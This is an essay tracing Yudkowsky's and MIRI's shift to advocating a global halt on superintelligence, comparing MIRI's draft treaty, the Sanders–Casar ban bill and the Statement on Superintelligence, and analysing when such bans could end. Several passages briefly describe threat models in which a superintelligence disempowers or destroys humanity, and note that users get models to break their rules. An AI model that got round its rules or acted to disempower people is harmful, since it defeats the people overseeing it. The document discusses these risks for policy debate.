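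He hoped the resulting boom would earn his government enough goodwill to do something about AI. He imagined a "Manhattan Project on an island", where well-paid researchers could work on AGI without publishing results that brought the end of the world closer. But he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". His doubt was about enforcement, since he already thought the danger was extreme and did not mention any right of developers to continue developing AI.

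By March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs. Other researchers and executives had just published a letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models, and he explained in Time magazine that he had not signed it because it asked for too little. He wanted the halt to be indefinite, with no exception for governments or militaries, and he thought countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He argued that nobody was close to knowing how to survive a superintelligence, and that learning how might take thirty years or more.

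MIRI announced the same change in January 2024. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about governments agreeing to hold back AI development for a very long time. The January announcement, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), attributed some of this hope to ChatGPT, which had led policymakers and others to discuss extinction more seriously. In May, Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) gave the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the research.

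A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* at the Effective Altruism Forum had long hoped for the change, reasoning that people who cannot speed up alignment work have to slow down capabilities work. This argument holds only if somebody uses the extra time, and MIRI did continue to support some technical research. But its pessimism about alignment rested partly on its own lack of results, and one small institute's failures are weak evidence about what larger teams might achieve.

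Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the general public in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is narrower than the title. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes them as predicting extinction from a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and on anything like the present understanding of AI.

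Scher and colleagues at MIRI worry about current techniques because an automated training process, rather than engineers writing code line by line, produces a modern AI's behaviour. The process sets hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can read them well enough to explain why the AI made a choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers still fail at much easier problems, such as preventing users from getting a model to break its rules. They can correct those failures afterwards, but they could not correct a superintelligence that had already disempowered them.

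This argument would not apply to a superintelligence that its makers really understood. In that respect, Yudkowsky still holds to the rule he adopted in 2002, which was not to go further until he knew it was safe. He applied the rule to his own project then, and now wants governments to apply it to everyone's. Since 2002, his view of the danger has changed much less than his expectations about research and politics have.

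### The old case against suppression

Yudkowsky was still undecided about Nonsuppression a few months before he published it. In a September 1999 email thread, *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, a subscriber quotes him as "still running the numbers" on whether to include it among his principles, and replies that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea. Yudkowsky had already told the list that once Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, had the technology, he would favour its "immediately conquering the world" so that nobody else could get it. He was therefore willing to accept far more coercion than an AI treaty would involve once somebody had the technology, but his four arguments in the *Principles* were against stopping people from developing it at all.

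MIRI has gone furthest in answering his pragmatic argument that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. Scher and colleagues accept that partial bans fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that would offer others security and access to AI for joining, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

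The coalition would enforce the halt mainly through hardware. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. This partly answers what Yudkowsky told Horgan in 2016. Computers are still everywhere, but training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can look for.

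The answer may not last, because better algorithms let people do more with the same chips. The coalition would also have to restrict research, which is much harder to detect than a warehouse full of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that progress in AI could defeat their scheme and that the political will for it does not yet exist. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

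In 2000 Yudkowsky used the prisoner's dilemma to justify a truce between people who feared AI and people who feared nanotechnology, because sabotaging each other's technology would hurt everyone. He has since abandoned that truce. Scher and colleagues now use similar reasoning in favour of a ban, but in their version the harm to everyone comes from building AI. They describe AI companies as stuck in a "collective action problem", in which people who fear the outcome keep building because others will, as Musk has indicated he does.

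His warning that fear of one technology would spread to others has been answered much less fully. Scher and colleagues write that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", and they try to restrict only research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. MIRI's draft would let people go on using existing AI, but MIRI can't control what restrictions others might adopt.

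In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Five months later, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cited their call in a draft bill to halt construction of new AI data centres. Calls for restrictions seem to be widening, as Yudkowsky predicted, but so far mostly within AI. Representative Greg Casar, who later joined Sanders in proposing a ban on superintelligence, told reporters he was excited about medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

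The ethical argument is the one Yudkowsky has most plainly given up. In 2000 he wrote that he could not presume to know better than the people developing "dangerous" technologies. He is now confident that he knows better than AI developers, and he wants governments to overrule them.

A defender could reply that the same humility now favours stopping. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, and that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous. They therefore set the limit low, which is reasonable given that uncertainty. But in 2000 Yudkowsky concluded from his own ignorance that he should leave the developers alone.

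### What he still wants

Yudkowsky still supports enhancing human intelligence, as he did in 2002. A worldwide halt to AI would give researchers much more time to work on this. Their work might also help to end the halt, since more intelligent people would have a better chance of solving alignment.

By 2016 he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because people had given it too many incompatible meanings. He told Horgan that he did not want to be a cyborg and doubted that people merging with machines would produce the first superhuman minds. But he still wanted a very long life and expected that each day he would want to live one more.

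Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian in the *Principles* allowed for people "advocating only a particular kind of Singularity". Someone who campaigned to ban superintelligent machines and funded research on increasing human intelligence would still fit it. Most supporters of a ban would not, because they have never called for superhuman intelligence of any kind.

### How the bans would end

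People who want to stop superintelligence have very different views about what comes afterwards, as three current texts show. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio signed. Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement the following month. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Act contains both a ban and a pause, with different terms.

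| Proposal | What would end it | Who decides | Can anyone measure it? | Does it lapse without renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "Broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" | Nobody in particular | Partly, with surveys, if somebody sets the thresholds | No |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A solution to "critical alignment challenges" | A council that starts with the United States and China | There is no accepted test | No, it depends on a condition and not a date |
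| The Act's ban on superintelligence | Nothing, since it is permanent | A later Congress could repeal it | There is nothing to measure | No |
| The Act's pause on advanced AI | A fully staffed new department that has set clear rules | The department, once Congress and the president have set it up | Mostly | It ends when the department is ready |

The signatories of the Statement want a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists and the public are satisfied. This is a minimum condition, so governments could keep the prohibition after both groups had agreed without breaking the Statement's terms. The Statement also does not specify which scientists count or how many of them make a consensus. A government could choose a figure and commission a survey, which today would almost certainly find no consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which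 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

The Statement makes public buy-in a separate condition, so people could reject a superintelligence that every expert considered safe. Yudkowsky gave the public no such veto over the machines he proposed in 2000 and 2004. The Statement therefore differs from the founders' plans on who should decide whether to build superintelligence, even if some of its supporters still hope for the same future.

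Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence "for as long as is necessary" to solve the main alignment problems, and suggest this could take decades. The word "premature" in their title implies that a later superintelligence might be acceptable. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise limits its prediction of catastrophe to "present methods", and presents the draft as one example of an agreement countries might make.

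An Executive Council would run the agreement, which Scher and colleagues want to keep flexible by giving few parties a say in changes. The council could end the halt gradually by raising the limits on training. In practice, either superpower could also end the halt by leaving the agreement, because the plan depends on both.

Inspectors could check whether a country was obeying the agreement far more easily than the council could judge whether researchers had solved alignment. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, which leaves open what chance would be acceptable. They point out that regulators already take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

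Suppose the council took that comparison literally as its standard. A risk a hundred times less likely than 10 per cent is one in a thousand, and a disaster that killed a million times fewer people than extinction would kill about 8,200, so the expected toll is roughly eight deaths. A risk of extinction would have the same expected toll if its probability were about one in a billion. No test could show that an unfamiliar machine was that safe, so the halt would never end. Scher and colleagues use the comparison only to argue that 10 per cent is too high, but a council would need a number or some other standard, and a very cautious standard would make the agreement permanent.

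### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders and Casar openly proposed to "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI. Congress could later repeal a permanent ban, but the sponsors give no condition under which it should.

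Sanders and Casar seem to have narrowed their proposed ban before introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plans, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would also cover AGI. The bill itself covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

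The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so MIRI's agreement would forbid new systems of that size, but the Act's pause would not. The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could end it quickly by filling the posts and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty, so its end would be little evidence that anyone knew how to control a superintelligence.

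Some limits might also remain after the pause. The bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six of these, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable, but the bill's sponsors had already said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI.

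Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its objection relies on the sponsors' own words. If its reading is right, a company could not lawfully build a model like today's best ones without removing the listed abilities, even after the department opened. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would indeed supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

The Act also does less than MIRI's draft to address concerns about foreign competitors. It would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would begin immediately, whatever China did. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere had objected to this. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about half a year.

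Some supporters of the Act seem to want less than a permanent ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, as favouring a ban "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Even Casar said the shorter bill he proposed in November, against AI that builds better AI, should apply "until we have better control on the situation". The Act's ban is permanent, as some in the coalition want, but others hope to lift it one day.

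### Whether anyone could reach the end

A ban that continues by default can outlive the reason for it. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would impose a moratorium on data-centre construction. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the bill as saying the moratorium would last until Congress passed new legislation that "expressly terminates" it. If Congress could not agree on that legislation, construction would stay illegal even after most members had stopped fearing AI.

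A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that researchers need 30 years to solve alignment, and that governments then have a one-in-ten chance each year of lifting the ban. The ban would last 40 years on average. If the yearly chance were one in a hundred, it would last 130 years on average, and politics would account for most of the delay. In Bostrom's model, in which 2.5 per cent of people die each year, about 37 per cent of those now alive would still be living after 40 years and about 4 per cent after 130, so even a temporary ban could outlast nearly everyone now alive.

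A delayed version of the founders' aim differs most from the original in who would live to see it achieved. Yudkowsky once opposed delay because he wanted his grandparents to live until the Singularity. If a ban lasted several decades, most people who are old today would die before it ended, unless cryonics worked or medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares support cryonics, so they can consistently hope that some people will be able to wait, although hardly anyone has signed up for it.

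A sunset clause, which would end the ban on a fixed date unless governments renewed it, would make an accidentally permanent ban less likely. But if governments failed to agree on renewal and nobody had yet solved alignment, the race could resume. Someone who expects that race to kill everyone should prefer a ban that continues by default, while someone who puts the risk at one per cent might prefer the sunset clause. A fixed date also does not guarantee that the ban would end. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

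MIRI's draft describes the halt as lasting until someone can build superintelligence safely, which is consistent with wanting to delay it. The Act's ban is inconsistent with that aim, but Sanders and Casar did not come from the Singularity Institute. Their bill is therefore evidence that the campaign has new allies, not that the founders have given up their original hopes.

Whether MIRI's halt could end depends on whether researchers can learn to make AGI safe without a concrete design to study, which Legg doubted in 2008. Bostrom, who advises reaching AGI first and then pausing, also assumes that safety research goes much faster with a real system to examine. Under MIRI's agreement, researchers could study existing models and new ones trained below the limit, and the new ones would become more capable as algorithms improved. They could not train the much larger systems whose behaviour they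 most need to understand. The halt could end if theory, smaller models and perhaps more intelligent researchers are enough, but not if researchers can learn to control the larger systems only by building them, because the agreement would forbid those experiments.
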